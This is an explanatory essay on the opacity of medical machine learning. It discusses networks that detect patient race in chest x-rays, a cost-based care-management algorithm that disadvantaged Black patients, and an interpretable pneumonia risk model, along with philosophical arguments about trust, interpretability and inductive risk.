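Many programs for reading x-rays use a *convolutional network*, whose first layer consists of small filters. A filter might be a 3 × 3 grid of weights, with −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. The computer places it over a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the matching weight and adds the products. If the patch has a brightness of 10 in its left and middle columns and 90 in its right, the total is 3 × 90 − 3 × 10 = 240. If the patch is evenly grey, the total is 0. This filter gives high totals where the image changes from dark to bright, from left to right, such as at the edge of a rib. The computer moves the filter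 across the image, replaces negative totals with 0 and stores the results as a new grid.

The second layer applies its filters to these new grids instead of the x-ray, and every later layer works on the output of earlier ones. DenseNet-121, a network that x-ray researchers often use, has about seven million weights and reduces each image to 1,024 numbers. Finally, a logistic regression like the invented bank's turns those numbers into a probability that, say, a lung has collapsed. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the program flags the x-ray.

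We can read the edge filter because its inputs are pixels. A weight in the eightieth layer multiplies a number that already depends on thousands of earlier weights, so we can't interpret it without them. An engineer can repeat the calculation and get the same probability, but a record of billions of multiplications doesn't give a doctor an explanation to check against the x-ray.

Not knowing why a network gives a particular output for an x-ray is different from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced the weights. An engineer could record every training image and every adjustment, repeat the training exactly, and still not know what the finished network responds to. Conversely, anyone can see what the edge filter does, even if nobody knows why training produced it. For race, the question about outputs is which features of an x-ray reveal it, and the question about training is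 why a network that has only learned to find disease would store information about race at all.

### The 2022 experiments

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three collections of chest x-rays containing about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The patients had reported their own race, which the researchers treated as a social rather than a biological category.

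They measured success by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. Suppose a program scores two x-rays chosen at random, one from a Black patient and one from a patient of another race. The AUC is the probability that the Black patient's x-ray gets the higher score. It is 0.5 for a program that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

The AUC for Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99, and it stayed above 0.95 when the researchers tested each network on another hospital's x-rays. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.96), neck x-rays (0.91) and mammograms (0.81).

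The researchers then looked for an explanation. They tried to predict race from other facts about the patients, without the images, and they removed information from the images to see whether the networks became less accurate.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers tested | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | The index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | These two facts alone | 0.61 |
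| Different diseases | The diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| All of age, sex, disease and build | These facts together | 0.65 |
| Denser bones | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |

The networks could still recognise race after the researchers damaged the images. In most cases, a network did almost as well with one ninth of an x-ray as with the whole. Adding random noise lowered the AUC only to between 0.74 and 0.80. The networks did better than chance even when an x-ray was reduced to a grid of four pixels by four. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were x-rays, but the networks still recognised race well.

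*Saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, did not help either. When the researchers covered the highlighted areas, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67.

Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could see race in an x-ray. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* by showing 480 chest x-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. The radiologists identified sex fairly well but were barely better than chance at identifying race.

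### Where the signal comes from

Gichoya and colleagues ruled out less than their table of failed explanations suggests. They could test only what the hospitals had recorded, and they acknowledged that clipping the bright areas may have left some bone visible. One of their results also fits poorly with the claim that disease is irrelevant. When they trained a network on x-rays with the same mix of diseases in each group, the AUC fell to 0.75, though part of that drop may have come from having fewer training images.

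They also thought it unlikely that the networks relied on how hospitals take x-rays, because the signal carried over from one hospital to another. Later work casts doubt on this. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes a study by William Lotter which found that technical settings, such as the direction of the x-ray, contribute a great deal to the signal. Staff usually x-ray standing patients from behind and bedridden patients from the front, so the direction gives information about how ill a patient is and where in the hospital they are. Sutariya and Petersen also cite Burns and colleagues, who could predict race from a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. This count contains no anatomy, so part of the signal may come from exposure and contrast.

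In ultrasound videos of the heart, networks predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well to other institutions. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) concludes that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *RadDiff* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about chest x-rays, using software that describes in words how two sets of images differ. X-rays that a network confidently classified as White more often showed certain tubes and implanted ports, which probably reflects hospital practice. But the network may not use the differences that the software describes, and a tube in one place cannot explain why almost any ninth of the image is enough to predict race.

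The signal therefore probably has several sources, including how hospitals take x-rays, and nobody has produced a complete list. Four years of research have explained part of the pattern, but radiologists still cannot see it.

### Whether diagnostic programs use it

A network that can learn to recognise race does not necessarily use race when detecting pneumonia. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledged that they had found no new inequality in diagnosis, but also wrote that such models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. Their experiments do not support the second claim, because they trained the networks specifically to recognise race.

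Sutariya and Petersen took a network trained only to find diseases, froze its weights, and trained a new final step to predict race from the numbers it produced. The AUC was 0.64, far below 0.98. Yang and colleagues did the same with CheXzero, which was trained to match x-rays to doctors' reports, and got 0.78 for Black patients. The two teams used different test images, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a diagnostic network keeps much less information about race than an x-ray contains, and that broader training may preserve more of it. Sutariya and Petersen also report that Ben Glocker and colleagues found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose disease adds little of it.

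However, diagnostic programs make different errors for different groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021) found that underdiagnosis was more common among Black patients, women and younger people. Underdiagnosis means that a program wrongly reports that an ill patient is healthy, and the patient may go untreated. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in CheXzero. On 666 x-rays, it detected disease about as well as radiologists but had larger gaps between groups than they did. Black patients make up about 5 per cent of the collection, so the comparison by race probably rests on only a few dozen images of them.

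A program can produce such gaps even if it separates ill from healthy people equally well in every group. Suppose it flags every x-ray that scores 55 or more, and each score in group B is 20 points lower than it would be in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of healthy patients | 20, 30, 40, 60 | 0, 10, 20, 40 |
| Scores of ill patients | 50, 70, 80, 90 | 30, 50, 60, 70 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
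| Ill patients missed | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| AUC for the disease | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The program ranks patients equally well in both groups, since the ill patient has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs in each group. But it misses twice as many ill patients in group B, because the threshold is too high for them.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest x-ray models for this pattern. No model showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either of the two hospitals that had recorded patients' race. But 107 of the models had significant racial differences in false alarm rates in one hospital, with a typical gap of 12 per 100 x-rays without the disease, and 54 did in the other, with a typical gap of 6. Differences in missed disease were not significant in either hospital, so these results are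 stronger evidence of unequal false alarms than of underdiagnosis. The groups were small enough that the tests could have missed moderate differences in AUC.

The cause is still unclear. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the underdiagnosis of Black patients tends to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, in the same hospital, with x-rays taken from the same direction, 88 of the 117 models still had unequal false alarm rates. But they did not account for the mix of diseases. An x-ray without a collapsed lung may still show pneumonia, so a group with more of the other illnesses could have more false alarms.

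Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether training was responsible. They trained 22 networks of their own, some with equal numbers of images from each racial group and some with all mention of race and sex removed from the reports. The pattern did not change, and it appeared even when they left a network's weights at their random starting values and trained only the final step. The gap therefore does not seem to depend on anything specific a network learns about race.

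### An inequality without a visible error

Suppose Grace, who belongs to group B, has a collapsed lung. The program gives her x-ray a score of 50, so it does not flag her, and her x-ray waits behind those of patients it did flag. A radiologist who later reads it may see the collapsed lung and conclude that the program made an ordinary mistake. Nothing in the image shows that such mistakes are twice as common among patients in group B.

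To discover that, someone has to compare many patients, and the hospital has to know each patient's group. Of the five x-ray collections Yang and colleagues used, three do not record race. An audit can also compare only the groups someone has thought of. If a program works badly for people who share a characteristic that nobody records and no radiologist can see, their missed diagnoses will look unrelated.

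Developers who find a racial gap cannot remove it by deleting race from the data, as Amsterdam deleted nationality and gender from Smart Check, because the program never received race as a separate input. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone can filter it out of the images. Sutariya and Petersen tried something milder, blacking out everything except the lungs and the area around them. The network then revealed less about race at a second hospital, with the AUC falling from 0.62 to 0.57. But its average AUC for diagnosis also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70, and the average gap between racial groups stayed at about 0.08. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs preserved the accuracy and narrowed the gap slightly, to 0.07. Neither method made any real difference to what the network revealed about race at the hospital whose x-rays had trained it.

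Changing the threshold may be more effective. If the program flagged patients in group B at 35 instead of 55, it would miss one in four ill patients in each group. But the hospital would have to ask for every patient's race and treat the same score differently because of it. Many doctors would be uncomfortable with this, since American medicine has recently been removing race from formulas such as the one for kidney function. It is also unclear which threshold should apply to someone with one Black and one Asian parent. Lotter found a more attractive option. Setting a separate threshold for each direction from which the machine takes x-rays reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups, and staff did not need to know anyone's race.

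None of these remedies requires anyone to understand the weights. The main obstacle to detecting unequal diagnosis is missing data about patients, and a hospital with good records can find and reduce a gap even if nobody understands the program. But complexity opacity prevents people from explaining the program's results. If Grace asks why the program missed her collapsed lung, the hospital can give her error rates, but neither it nor the developer can tell her whether her race affected her score. In Rotterdam, by contrast, officials had colleagues who could have answered such a question.

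Methods for detecting these shortcuts can also be unreliable. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) compares 13 methods for testing whether a medical image network relies on race, sex or age. Three always reported a shortcut, even in test data that contained none. The paper therefore recommends checking whether several methods agree.

### What patients agreed to reveal

Boston's MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert, two of the x-ray collections in the 2022 study, became available to researchers in 2019, after the hospitals had removed names and other identifying details. If a patient had asked at the time whether her x-ray could reveal her race, a radiologist would have honestly but mistakenly said no.

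This is an example of what Müller calls deep opacity, because even the best experts could not have known what later methods would find in the images, or what the images would reveal when combined with other data. Deep opacity therefore concerns the data more than any particular network, and a hospital could face it without using machine learning.

Müller thinks that deep opacity weakens anonymity as well as informed consent, which requires a person to know at least the main consequences of agreeing. Data that provably revealed nothing about anyone would contain no information, so useful data always carries some risk. Someone who has only the images can now use a network to predict a patient's race, along with age and sex, which networks predict even better. Race alone does not identify a patient, but each extra fact makes it easier to match an x-ray with a name in another database. The 2022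 study did not itself expose anyone in particular, since the researchers already had the patients' recorded race.

Patients consent to surgery without knowing everything that could go wrong, but a surgeon can list the known risks and say how often each has occurred. No record of past cases shows how likely it is that someone will discover a new way to read old x-rays, so a patient who shares her images is mostly deciding whether to trust the people who will hold them. Her consent can still be meaningful if she knows who they are and if rules limit what they may infer later, such as a ban on insurers searching the images for signs of disease. It is much less meaningful once anyone can download the images.

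Müller also borrows from criminal law the idea that blame for acting in ignorance depends on what people believed and what they should have known. By this standard, the hospitals did nothing wrong in 2019 by assuming that medical images did not reveal race, but a hospital that told patients this today would be negligent.

Müller suggests adding noise to data as a partial solution. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they smoke, and each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads tell the truth, and the others pick "yes" or "no" at random. If 400 people say yes, about 250 of them are among the 500 who answered randomly. The other 150 are among the 500 who told the truth, so about 30 per cent of the group smoke. The researchers have a good estimate but cannot tell whether any particular person who said yes smokes.

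Adding noise works less well for x-rays, because a doctor needs to see the actual patient's lungs. Gichoya and colleagues' networks still recognised race in noisy images, and enough noise to hide race might also hide the disease. Noise can keep a patient's record private while researchers use it for training, but it does not stop a network from learning what race generally looks like in an x-ray and then inferring the race of someone whose records were never used.

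### Whether a good record is enough

Doctors might reasonably trust a diagnostic program because it is usually right, even if nobody can explain it. Durán and Jongsma defend this view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), which applies Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism to medicine.

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medical knowledge of causes is often so incomplete that it matters more whether a treatment demonstrably works than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain how lithium steadies a patient's mood.

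The research on race partly supports London. The explanations that experts found plausible, such as bone density and body build, mostly failed, but researchers found inequalities by simply comparing error rates, without any theory of how the networks worked. Requiring them to understand the networks first would have delayed that discovery.

But a program is reliable only for particular patients in particular conditions. In the invented example, the program misses 3 of the 8 ill patients overall, but it misses a smaller share in group A and a larger share in group B. Grace's doctor needs the figure for patients like Grace. Durán and Jongsma can accept this, because their theory requires evidence of reliability and can require it for each group. However, the hospital may not have that evidence, or may not know which groups matter. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance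 of AI Systems*, a 2026 review of research in the United States, found that several imaging systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups, so a hospital can't safely rely on a good average instead.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance in Boston and California, but the accuracy of an x-ray program can depend on each hospital's machines and patients. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the typical racial gap in false alarms was twice as large in one hospital as in the other. Drug trials also normally measure what happens to patients, while most of these studies compare a program's output with labels taken from earlier medical reports. If radiologists have overlooked disease in some group, a program that repeats their mistakes will look accurate. London's standard is reasonable, but few imaging programs have met it as fully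 as aspirin has.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, Véliz and colleagues argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a program is right 98 times out of 100 when it reports no collapsed lung. Grace's doctor may be justified in believing that her lungs are fine, but sending her home without looking at the x-ray would still be wrong, because a missed collapse could kill her and looking takes a few minutes.

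Setting the threshold also means judging which errors are worse. Lotfinia and colleagues set theirs so that each model would detect 80 per cent of cases in a sample of x-rays and miss one in five. This was a sensible way to compare models, but a hospital that used the same threshold would be deciding how many missed diagnoses to accept to avoid false alarms. Knowing how reliable a program is does not settle how to make that trade-off, and patients may have their own views about it.

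Durán and Jongsma agree that reliable results do not by themselves justify a doctor's actions, and that doctors must still deliberate about what to do. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. They still disagree about how much the doctor's deliberation suffers when the program gives no reasons. For a collapsed lung it probably suffers very little, because the doctor can check the x-ray. It suffers much more if a program predicts from a clear x-ray that a patient will develop cancer within five years. The doctor cannot check this prediction or tell whether it already accounts for the patient's smoking, which is the same difficulty Loomis had with his score.

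### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, whose team tried to reconstruct COMPAS, thinks people should build fewer black boxes instead of arguing about when to trust them. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), she argues that nobody should use a black box for an important decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. She finds that one usually does when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age and previous arrests.

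Rudin also objects to explanations added to a black box afterwards. If such an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If it doesn't match perfectly, it is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. In her example, a saliency map meant to explain why a network classified a photograph as a husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might be a flute. Saliency maps also failed to locate race in x-rays, which supports her objection.

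Interpretable models are harder to build for images than for arrest records, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's group has therefore worked on networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples. Such a network might match a shadow in Grace's x-ray to a similar one in an earlier patient's x-ray and display both. A radiologist can then judge whether the comparison makes sense, and ignore it if the two shadows are similar only in contrast.

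This would be an improvement, especially when the radiologist and the program disagree, but it would not fully solve the problem of race. The program still uses layers of learned filters to measure how similar two shadows are, and information about race could affect that measurement without being visible in either picture. Grace could also still fall below a threshold that is too high for her group. Interpretable models make individual mistakes easier to catch, but a hospital would still have to compare error rates between groups.

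### Whether this opacity is permanent

In 2026 several researchers argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than most people had believed. They study *neurons*, the units in a network that each produce one number. Earlier researchers had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that was right, nobody could understand the network by examining its neurons, so researchers trained additional models to separate the concepts.

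Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata, who helped find one of the original examples of superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers had made many of these discoveries. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After some ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were.

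Cammarata reports similar progress with language models. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in a newer model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

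Other findings support this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description in terms of neurons can be as compact as one that uses the additional models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons in a language model. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that do have several unrelated functions.

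Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what they contribute to its output. One neuron promotes the name "John" in texts about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect suggests a single job, although the texts that activate it suggest two unrelated ones. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

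However, someone could understand each neuron without understanding a decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions nearly as good. The smallest model in one family needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. No doctor or judge could read 286,000 neuron labels, even if every label were clear. Someone would have to summarise them, and the summary could leave out what mattered.

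Medical images may be harder still. InceptionV1 learned to recognise dogs, cars and other things people already have words for. The racial signal in x-rays seems to be spread across the whole image and survives when nothing recognisable is left, so a neuron that carries part of it may respond to a slight texture that has no name. Or each neuron may have an innocent description, such as "brighter tissue near the shoulder", while only the combination reveals race. Neither Cammarata's essay nor Shone and Dunlap's study tested medical networks, so it is too early to say whether the same methods would work on them.

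Some of the largest research teams have turned to more limited goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on detecting and investigating unwanted behaviour. A limited goal might also be enough for x-rays, because a hospital does not need to understand seven million weights if researchers can find the few hundred neurons that lower Grace's score and test what happens without them.

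As Zednik suggested, complexity opacity therefore looks like a feature of present methods rather than a permanent fact about neural networks. Deep opacity will probably last longer. If researchers learn exactly how one network recognises race, a hospital will be able to explain that network to patients, but it still won't be able to tell them what the next network will detect in the same x-rays.

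## A score that predicted cost in place of need: a US health-care algorithm

In 2019 four researchers reported that software for finding patients who needed extra medical care was passing over seriously ill Black patients in favour of healthier white ones. The software accurately predicted what each patient would cost, but hospitals were using its predictions to judge how ill people were. Nobody could explain how the x-ray networks arrived at their outputs, whereas the developer of this software knew exactly what it calculated. The doubt was about how predicted cost related to illness. This is link opacity, and it can affect people who understand every step of the calculation.

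### Understanding a model but not its link to the world

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which needs only a checkerboard and two types of coin. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. This continues until no coin has to move, and by then the board has split into separate blocks.

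Anyone can follow this procedure, but it doesn't show whether real cities became segregated through people's mild preferences about their neighbours or through racist institutions. To find out, researchers had to study why people move, and they found limited support for Schelling's explanation only years later.

Sullivan then compares two neural networks that are equally hard to interpret. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network's link to the disease is fairly well supported. The other network, by Wang and Kosinski, guessed people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites. With five pictures of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation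 and the shape of the face. But the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb.

Sullivan concludes that the lack of outside evidence limits what people can learn from such models more than the models' complexity does. That seems right, although looking inside a model can help expose a weak link. Wang and Kosinski, for example, used saliency maps to find how much their network relied on features such as make-up and hairstyle.

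### How hospitals used the cost score

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. The industry estimated that tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. The study did not name the software's developer, but news reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

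The software used a year of insurance records, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The developer deliberately left out race. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent. If a score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received a prompt to consider enrolment.

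Cost served here as a *proxy* for need, meaning a quantity that stands in for it. There are good reasons to choose cost. Ill people generally cost more to treat, insurers record every payment, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. The ten most widely used algorithms of this type had all been evaluated by how well they predicted costs.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Denise and Helen each have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure, all equally severe. Helen lives near the hospital and sees her specialists regularly, at a cost of $9,000 a year. Denise works hourly shifts, lives two bus rides away and misses many appointments, so her care costs $6,000. A hospital uses this formula and enrols anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000:

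predicted cost next year = $1,000 + 0.9 × cost this year

The formula predicts costs of $9,100 for Helen and $6,400 for Denise. Even if both predictions turn out to be exactly right, the hospital has given the place to one of two equally ill people because she was already getting more care. If each illness adds $2,250 a year to Helen's costs and $1,500 to Denise's, Denise would need six illnesses to reach the score that Helen reaches with four, so patients with equal scores can be unequally ill.

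Denise can read the whole formula. She can even have a correct counterfactual explanation, of the kind European courts want from credit agencies, that she would have got a place with about $1,780 more in medical bills this year. But she can't learn from either that bills are a poor measure of how ill she is.

### What the researchers found

Obermeyer and colleagues had data that outside researchers rarely get. They knew the software's inputs, its scores and what it was designed to predict, and they could link these to medical records, including laboratory results. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015.

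For each score R, they compared the two groups' average costs C in the following year and their average illness H, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. If a score is equally good at predicting costs for both groups, then:

average C at score R for Black patients = average C at score R for white patients

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly equal costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Northpointe defended COMPAS in a similar way, by comparing scores with later arrests.

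But the score failed the same test when the researchers replaced C with H. At the score where the programme began to select people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

This happened because less money was spent on Black patients' care. Their care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for specialists and planned hospital surgery, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several causes, including transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination and distrust of doctors. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more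 of the recommended preventive care. The researchers could not determine how much each cause contributed.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No software could fully achieve this, because the calculation relies on how ill people turned out to be.

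In a more practical test, the researchers changed the *label*, the outcome a model learns to predict. They trained three models on the same patients and inputs, again without race, and tested them on patients not used in training.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
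| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models perform reasonably well on ordinary measures of accuracy, and a developer could defend any of them. Yet the share of Black patients among the highest-scoring patients is nearly twice as large under one model as under another.

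Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked people at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. By the study's test, that difference could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had instead picked those with the worst predicted health among people with similar scores, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent.

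After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the test on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The developer could keep the same inputs and training method, so the fix was much easier than removing racial information from an x-ray.

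The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and it assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. That assumption remained untested, and it may be wrong for someone whose illness no nurse can slow down. Even a model that predicts illness perfectly cannot show who would benefit most, because benefit depends on what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme.

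### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that ran into a similar problem before anyone was harmed. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

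The researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, according to Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their death rate.

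Facchini and Termine distinguish three kinds of causal question. The first is about what to expect when we *see* something, such as how often patients with asthma die under the usual care. The second is about what will happen if we *do* something, such as how often they would die if the hospital sent them home. The third is about what would have happened to a particular patient if the hospital had acted differently. We can answer the first kind directly from records of past patients. The other two require assumptions about causes, which the usual training procedures do not supply.

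The project's leaders knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they rejected the neural networks because they worried about patterns they had not found. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression, in which they could see and change the weight for asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people could still read. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact and from some pairs of facts:

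risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. On data from 14,199 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It again learned the asthma pattern, and it also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk. The researchers suspected the same explanation for these two patterns but had not confirmed it.

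Reading the model exposed the pattern, but the curve for asthma looks no different from the curve for a factor that actually protects patients. Only the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treated patients with asthma showed why the pattern was dangerous. Even then, the right correction is unclear. Setting the contribution to zero treats asthma as harmless, which the doctors thought was false. Making it positive requires a number that the data cannot provide, because hardly any patients with asthma went without intensive treatment, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the curves as causal effects.

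Whether the model needs correcting also depends on who uses it. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before it can guide treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient may change that care.

### Accurate predictions without a justification

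If Denise asks why she didn't get a place, the hospital can truthfully tell her that it predicted her costs correctly, that its predictions are as accurate for Black patients as for white ones, and that it never considered her race. None of this is a reason to give the place to Helen instead. Denise might accept losing a scarce place to someone who is sicker or would benefit more, but she has no reason to accept losing it because she could not get to her appointments.

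Her complaint is also more serious than one about random error, because the difficulties that kept her from getting care in the past now reduce her chance of getting help with them. A lottery among equally ill patients would at least give her the same chance as Helen.

If a hospital said openly that its programme exists to save money, predicted cost would be closer to its real aim, and patients and the public could argue about whether that aim is fair. But total cost would still be a doubtful target, since the programme cannot save money on care that a patient will need anyway. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent emergencies and increase spending on primary care. The cost of emergency visits and hospital stays would therefore be a better target for saving money, and choosing it would also have raised the share of Black patients.

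Publishing the software's code would have shown that the label was cost, which the developer already knew, but not that $6,000 of care meant something different for Denise than for Helen. Kusner and Loftus argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020) that developers should explicitly model how such data came about. They add that many different causal stories usually fit the same data, so developers also need experiments and people who know the field. Those people include patients such as Denise, who could have told the hospital why her bills were low if someone had asked her.

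### How much evidence a score needs

People have to decide when to rely on a proxy, even though they can't be certain that it is good enough. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Many argue that how much evidence people should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is partly a moral question.

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan applies this to machine learning and argues that higher stakes require stronger outside evidence that the model's patterns hold in the world, and better checks that people have correctly identified which patterns the model uses. Both requirements are stricter for the sexual-orientation network than for the melanoma network, because people have long used the idea that faces reveal character to justify racism and eugenics, and because gay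 people face discrimination in much of the world.

A simple calculation illustrates the principle. Suppose using a score does an amount of good b if the proxy is sound and an amount of harm h if it is not, and p is the probability that it is sound. Using the score is worthwhile on average only if:

p × b > (1 − p) × h, which means p > h / (b + h)

If the good and the harm are equal, p has to be above 0.5, and if the harm is nine times as great, p has to be above 0.9. A hospital that uses predicted costs to plan next year's budget needs little further evidence, because it wants to know the costs. If it uses the same predictions to decide who gets a nurse, a mistake can leave a very ill person without help, so the hospital should first check the predictions against medical records.

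Sullivan's paper is about when scientists can claim to understand something, and it explicitly sets aside the question of when organisations may use a model. The argument seems at least as strong for decisions, but there are two complications. First, waiting for evidence also harms patients if the alternative is worse than the model, such as doctors choosing patients by who complains most. Second, the people who judge the risk rarely bear it. A developer loses sales by delaying, while the harm of a bad proxy falls on patients like Denise, so the developer's own values for b and h are a poor guide.

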